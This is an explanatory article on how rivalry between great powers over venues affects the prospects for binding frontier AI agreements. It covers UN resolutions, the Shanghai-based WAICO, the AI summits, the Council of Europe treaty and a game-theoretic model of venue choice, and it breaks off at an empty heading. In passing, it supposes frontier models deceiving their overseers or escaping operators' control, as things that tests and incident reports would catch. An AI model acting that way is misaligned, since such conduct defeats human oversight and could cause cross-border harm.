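# Forum competition between great powers and the prospects for binding frontier AI agreements

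## What forum competition is and what a binding frontier AI agreement would contain

Forum competition is rivalry between states over which international forum should make the rules on a subject. A forum, or venue, is any body, negotiation or standing process in which states discuss or make rules. Each state favours the forum whose membership, voting rules or agenda suit it, and resists those that suit its rivals. Great powers now compete this way over artificial intelligence (AI). The United States, China, Russia and the European states promote their preferred rules through different channels, including rival United Nations resolutions, a new organization in Shanghai, summits, treaties among like-minded states and direct US–China talks.

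This rivalry can make binding agreement harder or easier to reach. The effect matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because some researchers and governments fear that such models could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders. Rival venues can divide the members and diplomatic effort that a strong agreement needs, but they can also break a deadlock. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, a study with cases from development finance and elsewhere, treats the two effects as stages of one process. A rival institution at first lowers what everyone gains from cooperation. But because it is costly to set up, creating one shows that the discontented states are serious, and the other side may then offer terms it had refused before. The case studies only check whether this argument is plausible, so they do not show how often the later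 gain occurs.

### Choosing, moving and founding venues

Overlapping venues are common in world politics. A regime is a set of agreed principles, rules and procedures on one subject. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Their example is the ownership of seeds and plant genes. At least five clusters of international agreements bear on it, including the patent rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN biodiversity convention, and no rule of precedence settles conflicts among them. Raustiala and Victor expected negotiators in a regime complex to write broad rules that allow several readings and to leave the detail for later. The same tendency could make precise limits on AI harder to negotiate.

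Within a regime complex, states can choose a venue, move an issue to another venue, or found a new one.

Forum shopping means choosing the existing venue most likely to give a state the result it wants. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, Busch (2007) studied countries that could bring a trade complaint either to the WTO or under a regional agreement. When the United States objected to Canada's excise tax on certain magazines, it could have used its regional agreement with Canada, but it complained to the WTO and won on every count, as Scow recounts in *The Sports Illustrated Canada Controversy*. Busch argues that a complainant looks beyond the single case and considers where the resulting precedent would be most useful against other countries, and where it might be used against the complainant itself.

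Regime shifting means moving an issue from one venue to another in order to change the rules on it. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) takes the term from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stronger patent protection and could not get it at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country has one vote, so they moved the issue into the world trade talks.

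Competitive regime creation means founding a new institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of an existing one. Germany thought the International Energy Agency favored fossil fuels too much, so it led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, with support from Denmark and Spain. The United States resisted at first, but by January 2013 it had signed up, along with all but two of the older agency's other members. By then the older agency had also become more supportive of renewable energy.

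A coalition may try these moves in sequence, first shifting an issue to a second venue and then, if it is dissatisfied there too, founding a third. Morse and Keohane set two conditions for contestation between institutions that bear on AI. The conflict must extend beyond a single institution, so two competing resolutions in the UN General Assembly do not qualify, because states are contesting only what that body will endorse. There must also be an established institution to challenge. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) found that no institution had become the core regulator of AI at the global level. States are therefore competing partly over which venue will become established, unlike Germany, which challenged an energy agency that already was.

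According to Morse and Keohane, such contests begin after a coalition fails to change an institution from within. If the coalition has nowhere else to go, the old rules stand. If it has a believable alternative and no powerful member blocks reform, the institution adjusts and the coalition doesn't need a rival institution. Open contestation becomes possible when the threat to go elsewhere is not believable, or when some member can veto change. Their clearest case concerns UN sanctions on people associated with Al-Qaida. For years several governments complained that the people on the list had no fair hearing, and the Security Council changed little. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union regulation that applied the sanctions. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal, and in 2011 it strengthened the office. The challenge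 from a second institution improved a binding regime, but that institution was a court with power over 27 countries' compliance, and no AI venue has comparable power.

### What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement is a commitment that states accept as a legal obligation. It is usually a treaty, which a state normally joins in stages. Its government signs first. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature alone does not bind the state, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signatory must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the later, formal act of consent. In many countries the legislature must approve it, and in the United States a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

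Even then the treaty may not yet be in force. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that a treaty takes effect on the terms it sets for itself, often once a fixed number of states have ratified it. This can take years. States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these procedures, in May 1969, and LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* dates its entry into force to January 1980. The 1997 convention against landmines took less than two years, which Morse and Keohane call a record for a treaty of its kind. Several generations of frontier models could still appear in two years.

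States can also limit what a treaty demands of them through reservations and withdrawal. A reservation is a statement, made on joining, that excludes a provision or alters its effect for that state. For instance, a state might accept a duty to report AI accidents but try to exempt its armed forces. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and a treaty can forbid reservations altogether. Withdrawal is the right to leave, usually after a period of notice. A credible threat to leave gives a state extra influence over members who want it to stay.

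Most of what states have agreed on AI so far lacks this legal force. The General Assembly can bind UN members on only a few matters, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists as the UN's regular budget, certain elections, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. On other matters, it can only make recommendations. States often call a text a "declaration" to show that they intend no legal duty, though its content can later become binding, as provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 have under customary law. Company pledges are even further from a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that seven leading AI companies agreed on "voluntary safeguards", including security testing, with the Biden administration in July 2023. These safeguards gave no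 foreign government a right to complain if a company dropped them.

An agreement's legal form, however, is a poor guide to how states behave. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partner countries in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. It had no formal structure and no explicit legal mandate. Morse and Keohane report that by late 2012 more than 100 countries took part and there had reportedly been dozens of successful interceptions, though China, India, Brazil and South Africa stayed out. The Al-Qaida sanctions, by contrast, obliged every UN member under the UN Charter, itself a treaty, to freeze the assets of listed people. In the early years, few countries had the legal and administrative machinery to comply, and some did not know they had to.

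A treaty gives its members grounds for complaint when another member breaks it, and usually obliges governments to make their own laws comply with it. These advantages matter most where a state would gain by secretly breaking its commitments, and frontier AI may well be such a case.

### What states might agree on

A frontier AI agreement could contain four kinds of commitment. One is a rule on evaluations, under which governments would make developers test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people in charge of it. The agreement would have to specify who runs the tests, what result counts as a failure, and what a government must do when a model fails. It would also have to define "release", since a company can use a powerful model internally without selling it.

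A compute limit would cap the computing power used to train or run a model. Drafters often state such caps in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Computing power is an attractive target because it can be counted and few suppliers control it. However, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) observes that rules on computing power would affect almost every use of AI, including harmless ones.

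An incident reporting rule would require each state to tell the others, within a set time, when a model causes serious harm or escapes its operators' control. This is less demanding than a cap, but each state has to trust that its reports will not help a rival.

Verification is how parties check that others are keeping the agreement, and the other three commitments depend on it. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two of his co-founders proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, partly with verification in mind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control, but it failed. Tallberg and colleagues cite research on the plan which concludes that states must overcome mistrust and the fear of exploitation by other states before regulation of this kind is viable.

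People who take catastrophic risk seriously want states themselves to be bound because a country with looser rules may gain an edge, which leads its rivals to loosen theirs, and all of them may end up neglecting safety. One unbound state could also undo the others' restraint, since the harm would not stop at its border. A company's promise or a single country's law cannot solve either problem.

The terms a treaty needs depend on what the racing states want. Suppose two states both prefer mutual caution to a mutual race, and each fears being cautious alone. If both also prefer mutual caution to leading alone, good evidence that the other is complying may be enough to keep them cautious. If either would rather lead alone, the agreement also needs penalties or rewards large enough to make that state choose caution. Much of the disagreement about binding rules is over which of these cases describes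 the United States and China.

Timing is also a problem. The 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper predicted that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that progress would start with non-binding agreements. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can accept that forecast and still consider non-binding agreements inadequate.

### Depth against breadth

An agreement's depth is how much it requires of its members, and its breadth is how many states join. Deeper agreements tend to attract fewer members, because each added demand gives some state a reason to stay out. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate wanted the United States to join but doubted that the Senate would ratify a demanding treaty. They settled on national pledges and periodic review with few legal obligations, which a president could accept without the Senate. Cihon and colleagues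 point out that this also reduced every other party's obligations, and that American membership proved temporary. The landmine convention gave up breadth for depth by banning the weapon outright, and the United States, China and Russia all opposed it.

Negotiations among more parties also tend to take longer. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which opened in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The number of parties explains only part of the difference in time, because the later round also covered many new subjects.

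Competition between venues directly affects this trade-off. A club, meaning a venue that admits only selected states, can reach deep agreements because its members already agree on much. A universal body offers breadth. States that dislike a strict proposal in one venue can take the subject to another with no real power and still tell their voters that they are acting. But Cihon and colleagues also see an advantage in dividing up the subject, since a powerful state that would refuse a comprehensive treaty might ratify one or two narrow ones.

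The number of members is a misleading measure of how much a frontier AI agreement would restrain. Few countries can train the most capable models, so a modest treaty between the United States and China could restrain far more than a strict one among 150 states that excluded them both. This holds only as long as few countries have that capability.

There are four views on what forum competition means for a binding agreement. The first is that rival venues block agreement, because reluctant states can turn to another venue when one becomes strict. The second is that rival venues help, because willing states can settle part of the problem early and bring others in later. The third is that the United States and China will decide the matter between them, and the choice of venue will merely reflect their decision. The fourth is that states should not seek binding global rules on frontier AI at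 all.

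## Where states now negotiate AI rules

The United Nations has the widest membership of the venues where states now discuss AI rules. In 2024 and 2025 its General Assembly adopted three resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, so the United States, China, Russia and the European states all let them pass. In November 2026 members split 79 to 57 on a fourth text, which Russia introduced.

### Three resolutions without a vote

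The United States led the first resolution, 78/265, in March 2024. More than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, and UN News (2024) described it as the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI. Introducing it, the American representative said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*). The resolution called on states not to use AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. States also promised in it to narrow the gap between countries with the technology and those without it.

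China followed on 1 July 2024 with resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries to build and use AI. China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reported over 140 co-sponsors. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), reaffirms the American one and repeats its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", but most of its paragraphs concern aid. It encourages richer countries to offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfers "on mutually agreed terms". It calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which China could cite against American restrictions on chip exports. It also supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but only in international development cooperation.

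Both powers could accept both resolutions without giving up much, because neither required anyone to test a model, report an accident or limit computing power.

The third resolution, 79/325 of 26 August 2025, created two standing processes, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and settled how they would work. Governments had promised both in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN statement of shared aims on digital policy. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore assess how dangerous a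 kind of model is, but it has no mandate to prescribe how governments should respond.

The other process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments, companies and other interested groups together for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. In 2027 the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will contribute to a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

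The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records members' different reasons for welcoming the resolution. The European Union valued the panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to participants from outside government. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations without giving up its main demands for help in building capacity and a real part in making the rules.

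The two later resolutions exclude military AI, which the Assembly handles separately. At the session that opened in September 2025, it adopted a text on military AI by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against it, although the text did little more than arrange informal exchanges of views. This division suits frontier AI badly because one model may serve both civilian and military users, and a test of whether it can break into computer networks matters to both.

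### The Scientific Panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The consensus on the new processes did not last long. The United States had let resolution 79/325 pass, but it opposed the Dialogue at a Security Council debate the day before the launch on 25 September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The United States later asked the Assembly for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, for terms starting on 12 February 2026. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote.

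The United States objected to the panel and the Dialogue altogether. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the US representative called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained over one member, an expert nominated by Russia, because it believed he had close ties to Russian state institutions. Britain urged the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. Members could in principle address these doubts about the panel's independence with better procedures, but procedural changes would not resolve the American objection.

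The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven domains from the science of AI to human rights. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the accompanying press release. The panel warned that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users. The UN's experts have therefore brought catastrophic risk onto its agenda, but a co-chair's remark in a press release does not commit any government.

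The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its formal products were the presentation of the panel's report and the co-chairs' summary. It produced no agreement between states, and its mandate did not provide for one. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes broad appeals for adaptive rules, human rights and a narrower digital divide. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, above all children's safety.

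Song Haitao, a panel member who heads a Shanghai AI research institute, said that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI, audit its safety and set standards for it. Wang and Chen (2026), who report his remarks in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, write that the next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. If Song is right, a testing agreement open to all states would include many that could not check test results themselves. They would have to rely on another government, a company or a shared body that does not yet exist.

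The Dialogue's agenda also favors expanding computing power rather than limiting it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Resolution 79/325 seeks to address this by building up high-performance computing in developing countries. That aim is compatible with a cap on the largest training runs, which few developing countries could attempt anyway. But most members want more computing power, so the sponsors of a cap would have to show that it would not keep latecomers behind permanently.

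### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia brought its draft resolution to the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which discusses economic and development questions before the full Assembly's final vote. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) names the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. China is not among them. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 each had more than a hundred co-sponsors. The Russian draft's 13 points left out military uses and included a commitment to human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

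According to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), the Russian draft resolution on AI was meant to take stock of the first year of the panel and the Dialogue "in an intergovernmental format" and to confirm that member states supported them. It affirmed a central coordinating role for the UN in global discussion of AI. It also stressed technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and the need to overcome digital inequality.

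Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Russia had done considerable work to take account of other states' concerns. Some states had complained that the draft opened a parallel negotiation, quoted selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue and gave too much attention to open-source technology. Russia removed the most disputed passages, but many critics still voted against the text. The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while RAPSI and Kommersant give 42.

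The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. On the European Union's behalf, Ireland complained that the text broke with a previous commitment and sought to shape a separate UN process on digital policy before members had debated the substance of that process. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

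The United States opposes both the panel and the Dialogue, which explains its no vote. The European vote is harder to explain. The EU had welcomed the panel's appointment in a statement joined by Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland, yet all of them then opposed a text supporting the panel's work.

Resolution 79/325 helps explain their procedural complaint. It leaves the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to seek common understandings in 2027, and leaves the future of the panel and the Dialogue to the review of the Compact, which is probably the separate process Ireland had in mind. The Russian draft would have put some conclusions on record a year early and changed who reached them. Companies, researchers and campaigners take part in the Dialogue, while only governments vote in the Second Committee, where a simple majority is enough. This forum shopping within a single organization benefits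 a state that expects to be in the majority, while a state that expects to be outvoted has reason to resist it even if it likes much of the text.

Chumakov offered a different explanation, that some states did not want the text to prioritize helping developing countries or to express concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and states. Events in 2024 count against the first half of that claim, because the Chinese resolution passed without a vote that year and already contained technology transfer, linguistic diversity and the benefits of open-source software. The Russian draft went further by stressing digital sovereignty and extending the UN's coordinating role from development aid to the discussion of AI as a whole. States could oppose those additions and still support aid. However, the comparison provides little evidence about the United States, whose policy on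 AI at the UN had changed since 2024.

The sponsors' identity may also have mattered, although none of the reported statements gave it as a reason. Ukraine had already objected to a Russian nominee on the panel, and few Western governments were likely to want to endorse a text from Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

Some developing countries were also uneasy. Mexico voted for the draft but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Cuba supported the draft and argued that developing countries must help set the rules.

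The draft was due before the full Assembly in December 2026. If adopted, it would be a recommendation, like the earlier resolutions. A vote of this kind is weak evidence of how states would treat a binding agreement, because they can vote freely when the result doesn't bind them. But it does show that rivalry over procedure can divide states that support the same institution. The same rivalry could complicate the consultations planned for 2027.

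### China's case for the UN, and its organization in Shanghai

China presents the UN as the proper centre of AI governance. It argues that AI will affect every country, that a few countries control it, and that the UN is where the rest have a seat. The Group of 77 and China made this argument when the Assembly appointed the panel, and asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part. China's own representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China also appeals to sovereignty, arguing that a state should not have to adopt another's political values before it can help make the rules.

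China's call for UN leadership on AI also serves its own interests. Developing countries form a majority in the General Assembly, and the groups that Western states founded have mostly excluded China. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that China was also working outside the UN, through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a mainly Eurasian security group, while still calling for UN leadership. In May, China had agreed with the United States to work on AI guardrails, but there were few details.

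Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He also published a 13-point action plan, whose principles include respect for sovereignty, a development orientation, and "safety and controllability". Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. It does not list the United States or any member of the European Union.

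Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes WAICO as a treaty-based intergovernmental body headquartered in the city. A treaty can give an organization binding powers but does not always do so. China says WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, which could mean anything from training courses to common standards. The official announcement, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), is one sentence long and mentions neither powers nor a date of entry into force. The signing therefore did not show that WAICO could yet bind anyone.

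China's resolution drew far more states than the agreement on its organization, even though the agreement has few known obligations. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, which required nothing of them, while 29, about 15% of the UN's membership, signed the agreement. Those 29 signed on the first day, and others may join later.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, interpret the new body as competitive regime creation, meaning the creation of an institution to challenge existing ones. This description fits WAICO's relation to the Western clubs, which select members by shared values, better than its relation to the UN, because China backs the UN's role and resolution 78/311 already covers WAICO's main themes. WAICO and the UN could still compete for small delegations' time and for the authority to speak for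 developing countries.

### Summits, like-minded treaties and the Manchester Compact

The AI summits began with the subject closest to a frontier AI agreement, the risks of the most capable models. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed its declaration on those risks. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 29 signatories there and only 11, mostly Western, at the next summit in Seoul in 2024. The two meetings led to a network of government AI testing institutes.

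The summit series gained members and changed its subject in Paris in February 2025. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that 58 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. CSIS describes the statement as very short and concerned with access, jobs, sustainability and cooperation. The hosts won broad support by leaving out the hardest questions, but the United States, home to the leading AI companies, did not sign. It reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Britain, which wanted more on national security, did not sign either.

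India hosted the next meeting in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. The summits' names have changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", which roughly reflects how their emphasis has shifted. Each host sets its own agenda, and the summits have no permanent secretariat that could hold governments to what they signed at earlier summits.

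The Council of Europe negotiated a treaty. It is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it expelled Russia in 2022. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The convention obliges its parties to manage the risks of AI systems and to require testing before first use "where appropriate", which leaves each government a good deal of choice. It also lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. A party could therefore meet its obligations without submitting its most sensitive models to any outside test.

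The Group of Seven (G7) advanced economies chose a voluntary code. Through the Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, they ask companies that develop advanced AI to identify and test for risks before and after release. The code is more specific about frontier models than most UN texts, but a company that ignores it breaks no international obligation. In 2026 the G7 discussed a framework for "trusted partners", and The Next Web noted that G7 members had not consulted the Global South. Countries outside the group can see such a framework as a list written by others that may exclude them. China's offer of open membership appeals to them largely for this reason.

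Britain has proposed to try again with a wider group. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is an attractive venue because the United States, China, Russia and the European Union all belong to it. However, its leaders normally act by consensus and issue declarations, so any of them could block the compact, and an agreed text would still need a treaty or national laws to bind anyone. Burnham's list includes two of the elements of a frontier AI agreement, incident reporting and some form of outside checking, but not a limit on computing power.

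### Two attempts to map the field

These venues are a small part of the total. Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred institutions in a 2025 study that Guey and colleagues call the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. As Guey and colleagues summarize it, the study found that the institutions have no hierarchy, cluster in Europe and differ little in what they do. If many venues have similar functions, a state that dislikes one can forum-shop by taking the same issue to another.

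Guey and colleagues, four of whose five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, looked at fewer cases and asked what they stand for. They chose 15 prominent instruments and institutions so that Western bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies of the Global South and Chinese-led initiatives would all appear. From public documents they coded how each admits members, how much organization it has and which principles it emphasizes. A principle receives 0, 0.5 or 1, and five of the principles enter an index of orientation:

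orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores can range from −2, for a body that gives full emphasis to rights and safety and none to the rest, to +3. The EU AI Act scores −2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and WAICO +2.0.

Different combinations of scores can produce the same total, so a high positive total does not show that a body neglects safety. WAICO's +2.0 could be 2 − 0, 2.5 − 0.5 or 3 − 1, and in the last case it could have full marks for safety and none for rights. The convention's −1.5 could be 0 − 1.5 or 0.5 − 2, so it must score at least 1.5 out of 2 on rights and safety together. The index also leans towards the positive side because it adds three principles and subtracts only two. A body that gave full emphasis to all five would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development.

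The cases split more clearly on a separate score, from 0 to 2, for how much they emphasize closing the gap between rich and poor countries. None of the eight Western or like-minded cases scores a 2, while six of the other seven do. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organization to combine membership open to any state, no test of values and an agenda built around development.

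They reached that conclusion in a draft from June 2026, the month before the founding agreement was signed, and coded WAICO from Chinese statements about its proposed design. WAICO received the maximum score for breadth, 1.00, but only 1 out of 5 for organization, which counts a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The signed agreement probably raises the organization score. The breadth score reflects who may join, not who has joined. They also note that founding statements tend to be broader than the negotiated legal texts they were compared with, so WAICO may look more distinctive than it will be in operation.

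Whether a venue could produce a frontier AI agreement depends on who its members are, how binding its decisions are and whether it deals with model testing or computing power. The index cannot show this, so the table compares the main venues on those points. It includes the EU AI Act because the Act is binding, although it is a regional law, not an agreement between rival powers.

| Venue or instrument | Members | Legal force | Evaluations of models | Limits on compute |
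|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on civilian AI | 193 UN members | Recommendations | General calls for safe systems; no required tests | None; 79/325 seeks more computing capacity for developing countries |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members and other participants | None | May assess or discuss safety; cannot require tests | None |
| WAICO | 29 signatories | Treaty signed in July 2026; binds members only once in force | Safety is a stated principle; no known testing rule | None known |
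| AI summits | 29 signatories at Bletchley, 11 in Seoul, 58 in Paris | Declarations | Early summits encouraged testing | None |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that ratify | Treaty; binds parties once in force | Testing "where appropriate"; national security exemption | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven advanced economies | Voluntary code for companies | Asks developers to test advanced models | None |
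| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members, if they agree | Not yet negotiated | Independent checks proposed | None proposed |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | Binding law | Requires evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models | No cap; training compute helps decide which models face extra duties |

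## The view that rival venues block binding agreement

International lawyers call this problem fragmentation, meaning the spread of institutions with overlapping powers and unclear boundaries. Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argued that fragmentation is partly deliberate, and that powerful states keep the system divided because it then reflects their interests and nobody else can change it. Many other scholars see fragmentation as an accident of history, or even as healthy competition.

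Benvenisti and Downs describe four strategies of powerful states. These states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, and negotiate them at one-off or infrequent meetings. They avoid creating officials or judges with much independent authority. When a venue becomes too responsive to weaker states, they move to another or create one. Benvenisti and Downs trace these strategies back to the founding of the UN. The UN Charter required specialized agencies such as the International Monetary Fund to coordinate through the Economic and Social Council, but the great powers did nothing to make this happen, partly because they did not want that council to rival the Security Council.

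Much of AI diplomacy fits this description. The AI summits have no secretariat, the UN's scientific panel may not prescribe policy, and the United States turned against the UN processes after allowing them to go ahead. WAICO fits less well, because the powerful state that founded it wanted to attract weaker states rather than escape them.

Benvenisti and Downs were mainly concerned with inequality between states. Fragmentation has not stopped powerful countries from writing binding rules for others. But a frontier AI agreement has to bind the powerful countries themselves, so it would not achieve its purpose under a system that lets them avoid rules they don't want.

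The political scientist Daniel Drezner took the argument further in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), the last essay in a symposium that began with Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2007). Institutions help states cooperate partly by supplying a focal point, an outcome that everyone settles on because it stands out. A single set of rules shows what cooperation requires and who has failed to cooperate. Each new institution adds another possible focal point, and focal points are useful only when there are few of them. Drezner concluded that beyond a certain point, adding institutions returns states to a world where power settles disputes.

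### Holding out for a venue

A simple game shows how two states that both want an agreement can fail to reach one. State A prefers to negotiate in venue 1 and state B in venue 2. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B goes to venue 1 | B goes to venue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to venue 1** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A goes to venue 2** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither state can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Meeting in venue 1 is one equilibrium and meeting in venue 2 is another, but nothing in the payoffs tells the states which to expect. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that A insists on venue 1. B's expected payoffs are then:

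- from venue 2: 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*
- from venue 1: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

B will randomize only if its two expected payoffs are equal, which makes *p* = 2/3. By symmetry, B insists on venue 2 with probability 2/3. They meet in venue 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and in venue 2 with the same probability, so they meet only 4/9 of the time. Each state's expected payoff is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, less than the 2 it could have had by openly accepting the other's venue.

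Agreeing on one venue in advance removes the risk that the states choose different ones. The state that dislikes the venue receives 2 and has no reason to leave, because it would receive 1 by going elsewhere alone. If neither will concede, they can choose the venue by a public coin toss, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5.

The game also gives each state a reason to found its own organization early. Once A has visibly committed to venue 1, B gets a payoff of 2 by joining and 1 by holding out, so it should join. But B can reason the same way, and if both commit before talking, each gets only 1. People who hold this view fear that WAICO and the Western clubs are developing like this, with each side investing money and prestige in a venue that it will later find hard to give up.

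Unlike the players in the model, governments talk before they choose a venue and can attend several at once, so they need not choose blindly. The model also gives a split the same low value no matter how much the separate venues achieve. It ends when the states sign, so it leaves out the reason to cheat afterwards that a cap on computing power would give each side.

More seriously, the model assumes that both states want an agreement. Suppose A values having no agreement at 2.5. It will sign in venue 1, where it gets 3, but refuse venue 2, so a single venue helps only if it is the one A prefers. If A values having no agreement at more than 3, it will sign nowhere, and the dispute over venues is just an excuse. American opposition to the UN panel and the Dialogue is consistent with either case. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI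 Governance* (2026), governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. Choosing a venue would settle at most the question of who sets the safeguards.

### Weaker rules and easier exits

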